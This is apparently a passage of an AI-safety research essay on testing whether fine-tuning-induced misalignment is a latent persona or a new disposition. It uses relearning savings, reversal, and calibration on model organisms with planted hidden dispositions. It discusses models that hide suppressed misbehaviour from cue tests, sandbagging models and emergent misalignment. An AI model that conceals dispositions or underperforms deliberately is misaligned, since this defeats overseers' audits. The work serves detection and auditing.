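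The corrective training can distort savings too. It may teach the model the format and subject matter of the bad examples, which would speed up learning on the second exposure, or it may make the model more resistant to them. To control for both effects, the experimenter gives a never-exposed copy the same corrective training, then exposes it to the bad data and measures its time, T_c. If T₁ is 100, T₂ is 20 and T_c is 40, the ordinary savings are 0.8, but the savings due to the earlier exposure are 1 − 20/40 = 0.5.

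*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) shows how detailed such controls can be, though it studies facts, which are easier to control than dispositions. Zhou invented 576 facts, such as that the element of a creature called Myrorak is zoridium, and gave copies of the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B different histories for each one. In one history, the model learned the fact. In another, it saw the same name and answer in separate statements that never connected them. In a third, it learned a wrong answer to the same question. All the copies then trained on the same stream of other facts until they had partly forgotten the originals.

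When Zhou retaught the facts, models that had once learned them improved faster than models that had seen only the separate pieces. The advantage was about 0.7 of an update, or 18% of the time needed to learn a completely new fact. Having learned a wrong answer gave no advantage, so practice with the question alone doesn't seem to explain the result. The first group was still somewhat better at the facts before reteaching began, but the advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for this.

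The corresponding control for emergent misalignment would be a model trained on the same insecure code framed as teaching material. If the control learned broad misalignment as quickly as the model trained on plain insecure code relearned it, familiarity with insecure code would be enough to explain the faster relearning.

Zhou also found that the planned test for equal behaviour was impossible to pass. It required the answer distributions of two models with different histories to be within 0.03 of each other, but models with the same history and different random seeds were about 0.04 apart. Before calling a corrected model "back to normal", an investigator should measure how much untouched models vary after equivalent training with different seeds.

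### Lessons from machine unlearning

Researchers who study machine unlearning face a similar problem. They try to make a model behave as if it had never trained on certain data, such as private records, and then have to check whether the information is gone. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) found in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* that the information is often easy to recover. One unlearning method reduced Yi-6B's accuracy on the data it was meant to forget from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the learning rate. A single pass of training on that data restored accuracy to about 77%.

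This result is weaker evidence that something survived, because a pass through the forgotten data teaches the data again, and a model that had truly lost them would also improve. Recovery through other material is better evidence. Xu and colleagues found that related and even unrelated data could also help restore performance, though more slowly. The equivalent test for a disposition would be to retrain a corrected model on bad advice from a new domain and compare it with a never-exposed control.

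One study sorts forgetting by whether relearning can reverse it and whether it also damages what the model was supposed to keep. Repeated unlearning with strong settings sometimes produced losses that relearning could not repair, but it usually ruined the rest of the model too. The study found only one case that looked like permanent, targeted forgetting. Low savings on relearning may therefore mean that a model has become bad at learning in general. Measuring how fast the corrected model learns an unrelated behaviour would help rule this out.

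Relearning also revealed information that prompting did not. When unlearning had damaged a model broadly but reversibly, further training restored its performance, but adversarial prompts and five worked examples in the context did not. A corrected model may therefore pass a cue test and still fail a relearning test.

### Behaviour goes first, representations later

Relearning changes the model under test, so it helps to look for a trace directly. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, tracked a model's output and internal representations while fine-tuning suppressed part of what it had learned.

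For the main experiment, they invented a language of 16-token sequences whose grammar has four levels. At each level, a symbol can be written in several equivalent ways, like synonyms. They trained a small model on the full language and then fine-tuned it on sequences that used only half of the alternatives. The other forms were absent from the new data but not explicitly penalized.

The model soon stopped writing the missing forms. To test whether it still understood them, the experimenters replaced part of an input with a missing form that meant the same thing and measured how much the model's internal activity changed. For a long time the swap made little difference, so the model was still treating the two forms as equivalent. It could also still use missing forms in its input to predict what came next. Both abilities declined only after orders of magnitude more training.

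The suppression of behaviour and the loss of representations seem to have different causes. When Luo and colleagues varied the learning rate η, the time suppression took was proportional to 1/η, while the time the loss of representations took was proportional to 1/η². The first pattern is expected if successive updates push a weight in the same direction, because t updates of size η then move it a distance of about ηt. The second is expected if the directions vary at random, because the typical distance is then only η√t. Cutting the learning rate to a third would therefore make a steady push three times slower and random drift nine times slower.

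They confirmed this with a modified training objective that stopped lowering the probability of forms that were already very unlikely. The representations decayed just as before, so continued suppression did not cause the decay. Pulling the weights back towards their original values during fine-tuning could preserve the representations without slowing the suppression of the behaviour. A correction that uses a low learning rate, or keeps the model close to its starting point, is therefore especially likely to change the behaviour but leave the representations underlying it intact.

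### The relearning advantage disappears too

Luo and colleagues then retrained the models on the full language at different points. A model retrained after it had stopped writing the missing forms, but before it had lost their representations, relearned the upper three levels of the grammar much faster than an untrained model learned them. When retraining began after the representations were lost, the model had an advantage only at the top level. These results come from a single seed.

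The lowest level was an exception throughout. An untrained model learned it in very few steps, while the fine-tuned model took longer because it first had to undo the suppression, so savings were negative even while the representation was intact. Relearning at the other levels also began to slow before the representations changed, because further fine-tuning kept making the missing forms less likely. Relearning can therefore be slow because the suppression is strong, even when there is still something left to recover.

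A second experiment used real text. The experimenters trained a model with 34 million weights on documents that switched between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped producing French well before step 100, but its internal representation of French sentences began to deteriorate only after step 100. When the experimenters reintroduced French at step 100, the model recovered almost at once. When they did so from step 1,000 onwards, it took much longer, almost as long as a control model that had trained only on English. Behaviour also changed before representations with English and Turkish, but this happened in only some cases when the experimenters trained larger models to format code differently.

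This check has to distinguish values from capabilities such as grammar and languages. Any capable model needs some representation of cruelty to follow a novel, so finding one after correction would show a capability, not a disposition. It is more useful to measure how active the relevant features are when the model answers ordinary questions as itself, compared with the untouched model. By this measure, OpenAI's corrected GPT-4o had not fully returned to its earlier state.

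The cue test can also miss a trace that this measurement would detect. When Luo and colleagues gave their fine-tuned model the first half of a sequence containing missing forms, it interpreted them correctly but continued almost entirely with the permitted ones. The cue did not bring back the suppressed behaviour, even though the model could still relearn most of it quickly.

### Why the time of the test matters

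When an exposure creates a disposition and correction suppresses it without erasing it, the disposition becomes latent. Suppose a behaviour takes 500 training steps to produce in an untouched model, but only 20 to bring back soon after exposure and correction. Someone who tested only the corrected model would find normal answers and a very short training time, and would conclude that the behaviour had been latent. That would be true of the corrected model, but not of the model before the exposure.

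If ordinary training continues long enough, the trace may fade, and the number of steps needed to bring the disposition back may rise towards 500 again. A later investigator would then find no sign that the model had ever had the disposition. The three tests would give different answers about the same behaviour, and each could be right about the model at the time it was tested.

The investigator should therefore measure T₁ and the response to cues in both the corrected model and a copy saved before the exposure. Without that comparison, the investigator cannot tell from a short relearning time whether the persona came from pretraining or whether an earlier round of fine-tuning created it and a later round suppressed it.

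## Calibrating the tests on models with a known history and combining the results

Doctors can interpret a blood test because someone has tried it on people they already knew to be ill or healthy. Nobody can check the tests of threshold, reversal and relearning this way on GPT-4o, because nobody knows whether it had a latent malicious persona before it was trained on insecure code. Suppose good examples quickly undo the change in nine out of ten models with a latent persona, and in eight out of ten models with a new disposition. A quick reversal would then barely help to tell the two apart. To measure these rates, experimenters need models whose history they have chosen.

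### The design

The experiment starts with 40 copies of one model and has five stages.

1. **Plant.** Train 20 copies to have a disposition, such as favouring an invented trade guild whatever the user asks about. Train the other 20 for as many steps on harmless text in the same format.
2. **Suppress.** Give all 40 the same corrective training until the planted models stop favouring the guild.
3. **Match.** Check that the two groups now behave alike, and replace any model that stands out.
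4. **Expose.** Train all 40 on the same narrow data with the same settings, for example on shopping advice that quietly steers customers towards guild members.
5. **Count.** Have someone who doesn't know which models are which run the tests and record how often each pattern appears in each group.

The guild is invented so that the unplanted models are unlikely to have the planted disposition already. If the disposition were ordinary malice, they might have learned it from villains in their pretraining data, and the experiment would compare two groups of latent cases. The exposure should also differ from the planting data, or the planted models could have an advantage just from having seen the same examples before.

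The unplanted models need their own harmless training because fine-tuning changes a model's answers whatever the training data contains. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), adapters trained on neutral material raised one measure of belief by 13.9 to 24.4 points. Adapters trained on that belief added only another 5.0 to 16.7 points.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) show in *The Model Organism Lottery* that matching behaviour is feasible. They used seven training methods to give 61 small models harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in any military context. By adjusting the learning rate and the amount of data, they brought nearly all the versions of a quirk to within six percentage points of a reference model. Six points would be too loose for suppressed dispositions, where both groups should be near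 zero, so the experimenter should also match a continuous measure such as M.

Models that behave alike can still differ internally. Szablewski and colleagues used a second language model, trained to describe internal activity in words, to look for the quirks. It identified 41.1% of them in models trained directly and 16.3% in models that learned the same quirks by imitating another model's answers. A calibration that plants the disposition by only one method measures how well the tests work for that method, so the 20 planted models should come from several methods.

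Planting can also do damage. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule. On average, the models scored 86% as well as the original on a test of ordinary conversation and 47% as well on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked. A damaged model might learn everything slowly or change its behaviour at the slightest push, which would separate the two groups for reasons unrelated to the disposition. One remedy that Wang and colleagues propose is to mix the planted model's weights with the original's,

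W = (1 − q)·W_original + q·W_planted,

and choose a q between 0 and 1 that keeps the behaviour but repairs most of the damage. The same setting could bring different planted models to a common strength before suppression.

The suppression stage must hide the disposition without erasing it. Besides the slow random drift described earlier, weight decay could erase it. Luo and colleagues found that this common setting, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, can destroy representations after about 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, this is 100,000 steps, so a short correction is fairly safe. The experimenter can check that the disposition survived by retraining a spare copy of each planted model straight after suppression. A planted model that relearns no faster than an unplanted one has probably lost the disposition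 and no longer belongs in its group.

### Abilities hidden behind a password

The closest existing experiments hide capabilities rather than dispositions. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) trained models to show an ability only when the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored the ability without the password, even when the demonstrations covered only a narrow part of the subject.

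Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, made the abilities harder to recover. They added a second kind of model, based on circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activity on chosen inputs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting could reveal the true ability of both kinds of model, but steering could not. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning revealed what the circuit-broken models could do. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever possible, and their results suggest that combining techniques helps.

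A test's success depended on the task and on how the experimenters had hidden the ability. This matters for calibration because an investigator who had tried prompting only on multiple-choice questions would have overestimated how well prompting works.

Recovering a hidden ability also helps show only how often a test detects an ability that is present. A diagnosis also depends on how often the test gives the same result when the ability is absent. Fine-tuning is the most powerful way to reveal an ability, but it is also the technique most able to teach one, so calibration needs models that never had the ability.

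### Models that behave alike but relearn at different speeds

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained models with a known history in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They pretrained a small language model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model, which they call the oracle, on the English half alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle's outputs on both languages until the two models' predictions were almost the same. They trained a third model, which started from random weights, to imitate the oracle in the same way.

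All three now behaved almost identically, but the speed at which they learned Korean distinguished the one that had known it before. The experimenters trained each on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates and recorded each model's fastest learning. The model that had once known Korean recovered it rapidly. The model with fresh weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle, which had never seen the Korean data. The same happened with arithmetic, where the hidden skill was multiplication and division.

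In practice no oracle exists, so Lee and colleagues also tried three standard unlearning methods. The unlearned models quickly relearned the unwanted skill. They then used distillation, training a model with fresh weights to imitate an unlearned model. The new model kept the wanted behaviour but relearned the unwanted skill much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never had it. The result was weaker where unlearning had worked badly. In arithmetic, one method left the unlearned model with 6.8% accuracy on the forbidden problems and 62% on the permitted ones before distillation, compared with 1.3% and 80% for the best method.

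Distillation could produce matched pairs for the guild experiment. A suppressed model and a student distilled from it would behave alike, but only the suppressed model would still have the hidden disposition. The student should start from random weights or a different base model, because a student that shares its teacher's starting point can pick up the teacher's traits from seemingly unrelated data. Szablewski and colleagues used a different base model for this reason.

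Distilling into random weights costs nearly as much as pretraining. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a version that only partly scrambles the suppressed model before repairing it by distillation:

θ_start = (1 − α)·θ_suppressed + αβ·N,

where the θs are sets of weights, N is random noise, β sets its scale and α sets how much of the old model it replaces. Higher values of α made relearning slower and the repair more expensive. At its strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on filtered data for 60% to 80% of the compute. An experimenter could use a series of α values to make models that behave alike but have lost more and more of their past, and check whether measured savings fall steadily along the series.

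Savings in relearning can be small even when earlier training has left a real trace. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, trained speech-recognition models on one language and then switched them completely to another, to imitate children adopted from abroad. After switching from German to French, the models did about as well in French as models trained only on French (93.6% accuracy against 93.7%). They relearned German in 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only models took to learn it. They also needed 12.8% fewer steps than models that had started with English, so most of the advantage came from learning German, not just from learning another language first. Replacing the models' lowest layers with those of a French-only model removed much of the advantage.

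A rule that ignored savings below 0.2 would have missed this trace. The cut-off between "low" and "high" savings has to be set using the calibration models, and it may differ between kinds of disposition.

### Whether planted values behave like natural ones

The logic of these experiments also applies to values. Two models can give the same answers while their weights retain traces of different training histories, and only a comparison with a never-exposed model shows whether a given rate of change is fast. The rates themselves may not carry over, because a disposition planted by a week of fine-tuning may be shallower than one that formed over months of pretraining.

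*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of timing. The researchers included different shares of a set of music texts, from none to all, in a small model's pretraining, then trained every version on the full set until it stopped improving. All versions then predicted music texts about equally well. After further training on chemistry, the versions with music in their pretraining had forgotten less of it. Early exposure also helped when the total amount of music was held constant, although the early-exposure models did worse immediately after the music training. Matching models on their behaviour before further training would not reveal this kind of difference in how deeply they had learned something.

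The planting method matters too. *Believe It or Not* (2025) planted false beliefs in models in several ways and then challenged the models on them. The models gave up beliefs planted by prompting or by direct edits to the weights, but kept most of those planted by training on synthetic documents.

A shallow planting could bias the calibration in either direction. Suppression might erase a shallow disposition, so the tests would miss planted models but catch a natural persona. Or suppression might leave the disposition unusually easy to bring back. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study of models that deliberately underperform, raises the second possibility, warning that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that underperform because of goals they developed in training.

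The best remedy is to plant the disposition during pretraining. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came closest to doing this for values. They pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each, varying only the text about AI in the training data, and tested them on scenarios that each offered one aligned and one misaligned choice.

| Writing about AI in the pretraining data | Misaligned choices before post-training |
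|---|---|
| Mostly removed | 31% |
| As found on the web | 45% |
| Web, plus documents about misbehaving AI | 51% |
| Web, plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% |

All four models then had identical post-training. After this, the model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary web data. The same corrective training could also push planted models below unplanted ones in the guild experiment, so the experimenter may have to adjust the amount of suppression for each group. Tice and colleagues also report that the documents about well-behaved AI did not protect models against emergent misalignment. This doesn't show whether that misalignment depends on a latent persona, since even their filtered data would have left plenty of human villains for a model to learn from.

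They trained only one model of each kind because each run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip. Forty such models would take 800,000 hours. Adding the documents near the end of base training takes less computing, and in their experiments it changed the base models' choices even more. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) trains a quirk into an early checkpoint and then transfers it to the finished model. Models made this way were 30 to 46 percentage points less likely to believe in made-up entities than models that had acquired the quirk after post-training, so planting the quirk early also had fewer side effects.

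Testing values raises two difficulties that are mostly absent when testing skills. The first is scoring. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared models that differed only in the last stretch of pretraining. Differences in how easily refusal shifted held up under two separate detectors, but apparent differences in sycophancy reversed when the experimenters changed how they scored agreement. A pattern should therefore count only if it appears under at least two scoring methods. The second difficulty is choosing the data for suppression. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), fine-tuning for helpfulness pushed a planted compassion for animals below the level of the untrained base model, while fine-tuning on code left it not significantly different from that level. Ordinary training data contains nothing that works against skill in multiplication in the same way.

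### A diagnosis with invented numbers

Suppose the guild experiment is complete, and a developer has a real model that changed after fine-tuning. It shows a low threshold, an easy reversal and low savings, meaning the behaviour took almost as long to bring back as it took to appear the first time. All the counts below are invented.

| Pattern | Planted models (of 20) | Unplanted models (of 20) | Ratio |
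|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Easy reversal | 15 | 9 | 1.7 |
| Low savings | 14 | 4 | 3.5 |
| All three together | 11 | 2 | 5.5 |

The last column gives the likelihood ratio, which compares how common a pattern is in the two groups. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this ratio.

If the developer starts with even odds, multiplying the first three ratios gives about 15.6 to 1, or a 94% probability that the disposition was latent. But multiplying is valid only if the tests are independent within each group, so that one result for a planted model doesn't help predict its other results. The last row of the table avoids this assumption by counting the models that showed all three patterns. It gives 5.5 to 1, or 85%, which raises the chance of being wrong from 6% to 15%.

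If the tests had been independent, all three patterns would have appeared together in about 8 planted models and 0.5 unplanted ones, but they did so in 11 and 2. The excess among unplanted models weakens the combined evidence most, because the three patterns should very rarely have appeared together in that group.

Medicine has the same problem. *Defining the True Sensitivity of Culture for the Diagnosis of Melioidosis* applied five tests for a bacterial infection to a group of patients. A model that treated the tests as independent predicted that 49 patients would test positive on all five, but 69 did.

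One shared cause in language models is the size of the updates. Larger updates make a model pick up bad behaviour after fewer examples and lose it after fewer good ones, whatever its history. Suppose ten of the unplanted models got larger effective updates, and five of them have a low threshold and eight reverse easily. Of the other ten, one has a low threshold and one reverses easily. This gives the table's totals of 6 models with a low threshold and 9 that reverse easily. Even if the two patterns are unrelated within each group of ten, about four models should show both, whereas multiplying the overall rates predicts 2.7.

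The arithmetic of the tests also links their results. Savings depend on T₁, the original training time, which is nearly the same as the threshold. If bringing the behaviour back takes 9 steps, savings are 0.1 when T₁ is 10 and 0.98 when T₁ is 500. A low threshold therefore tends to lower savings. It also tends to raise the reversal ratio, which divides the corrective dose by the original one, so in this example "easy reversal" has to mean a small corrective dose in absolute terms. The tests may also share a judge and a set of questions, and a mistake in either would affect every result.

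When nobody has counted the combinations of findings, a cautious rule is to use only one of two strongly correlated findings. The rule comes from *Honey authenticity*, a paper on detecting adulterated food. Using only the savings result here would give odds of 3.5 to 1, or 78%.

Forty models are also too few for a precise answer. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 5.5 runs from about 1.4 to 22, which corresponds to probabilities between 58% and 96%. It includes the figure of 15.6, so this calibration is not even enough to prove that multiplying was a mistake. With 200 models in each group and the same proportions, the interval would narrow to 3.6 to 8.5. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* did not estimate detection rates because it had only ten models.

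The starting odds matter as much as the tests. If other evidence suggested only a one-in-five chance that the disposition was latent, the ratio of 5.5 would raise that chance to 58%. The tests may also disagree. Suppose the developer's model had shown a low threshold and an easy reversal but high savings, and that two planted models and two unplanted ones had shown the same combination. The ratio would then be 1, and the three experiments would not change the odds.

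### Reading the patterns against four hypotheses

Comparing the two groups in this design can separate models that had the disposition from models that did not, but it can't distinguish a latent persona from a weakened restraint or show that an old persona has a new cue. Those distinctions require further comparisons, such as a dose-response curve for the base model and a cue test on a copy saved before the exposure. Adding a group of planted models whose exposure ties the disposition to an arbitrary word would also calibrate the cue test.

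The table sets out what each hypothesis predicts. Many entries are conditional, which is why a single pattern rarely settles anything.

| Pattern | Latent persona | Weakened restraint | New link to an old persona | New disposition | Main confound | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | Likely, unless the persona was very improbable at the start | Likely, and lower still in the base model | Likely with the cue; perhaps no onset without it | Likely only if it has few parts | Update size; cut-offs in scoring | Same settings for all models; a continuous score |
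| Behaviour persists through later ordinary training | Unlikely if the data favour the Assistant | Likely if the data do not rebuild the restraint | Likely if the data lack the cue | Possible if the data have no bearing on it | Extra training steps | An unexposed copy with the same later training |
| Easy reversal | Likely | Likely if the restraint is intact but inactive; unlikely if it is gone | Likely on ordinary prompts, less so with the cue | Possible if the disposition is shallow | Effects of any further training; length and format of answers | Neutral training matched in length, format and loss |
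| Low savings | Likely, with a short T₁ | Likely if correction fully restores the restraint | Unlikely with the cue | Likely only if correction erased it, with a long T₁ | Long correction that erases old traces | A never-exposed copy with the same correction |
| Misbehaviour only with a cue after correction | Possible if the cue already worked before exposure | Possible where correction did not reach | Likely, with no effect before exposure | Possible if training always included the cue | A cue that itself suggests bad behaviour | The same cue in an unexposed copy |

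Format needs particular care in every row. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that changing the format of the training data reduced emergent misalignment by 52.5% on average. The internal directions associated with misalignment were similar after training on medical and financial advice (a cosine of 0.77 in one model) but unrelated after training on medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). Two exposures that seem to bring out the same persona may therefore have less in common than the models' answers suggest.

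A sound verdict includes the checkpoint, the exposure, the training settings and the behaviour measured. It also includes the odds with their uncertainty and a description of the calibration models behind them, and it separates the origin of the persona from the origin of its cue. For the invented case, it might read: "This model was probably already close to the disposition before fine-tuning (5.5 to 1, interval 1.4 to 22, from 40 models with an invented quirk). The link to coding prompts is new, since the same prompts had no effect on the earlier copy."

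"Undetermined" is the right verdict when the interval for the ratio includes 1, when the result changes with the scoring method, or when the calibration models differ too much from the real one in size or training. It is often right too when nobody saved a copy of the model before the exposure. The investigator should name the missing measurement so the developer knows whether to run another experiment or start saving checkpoints.
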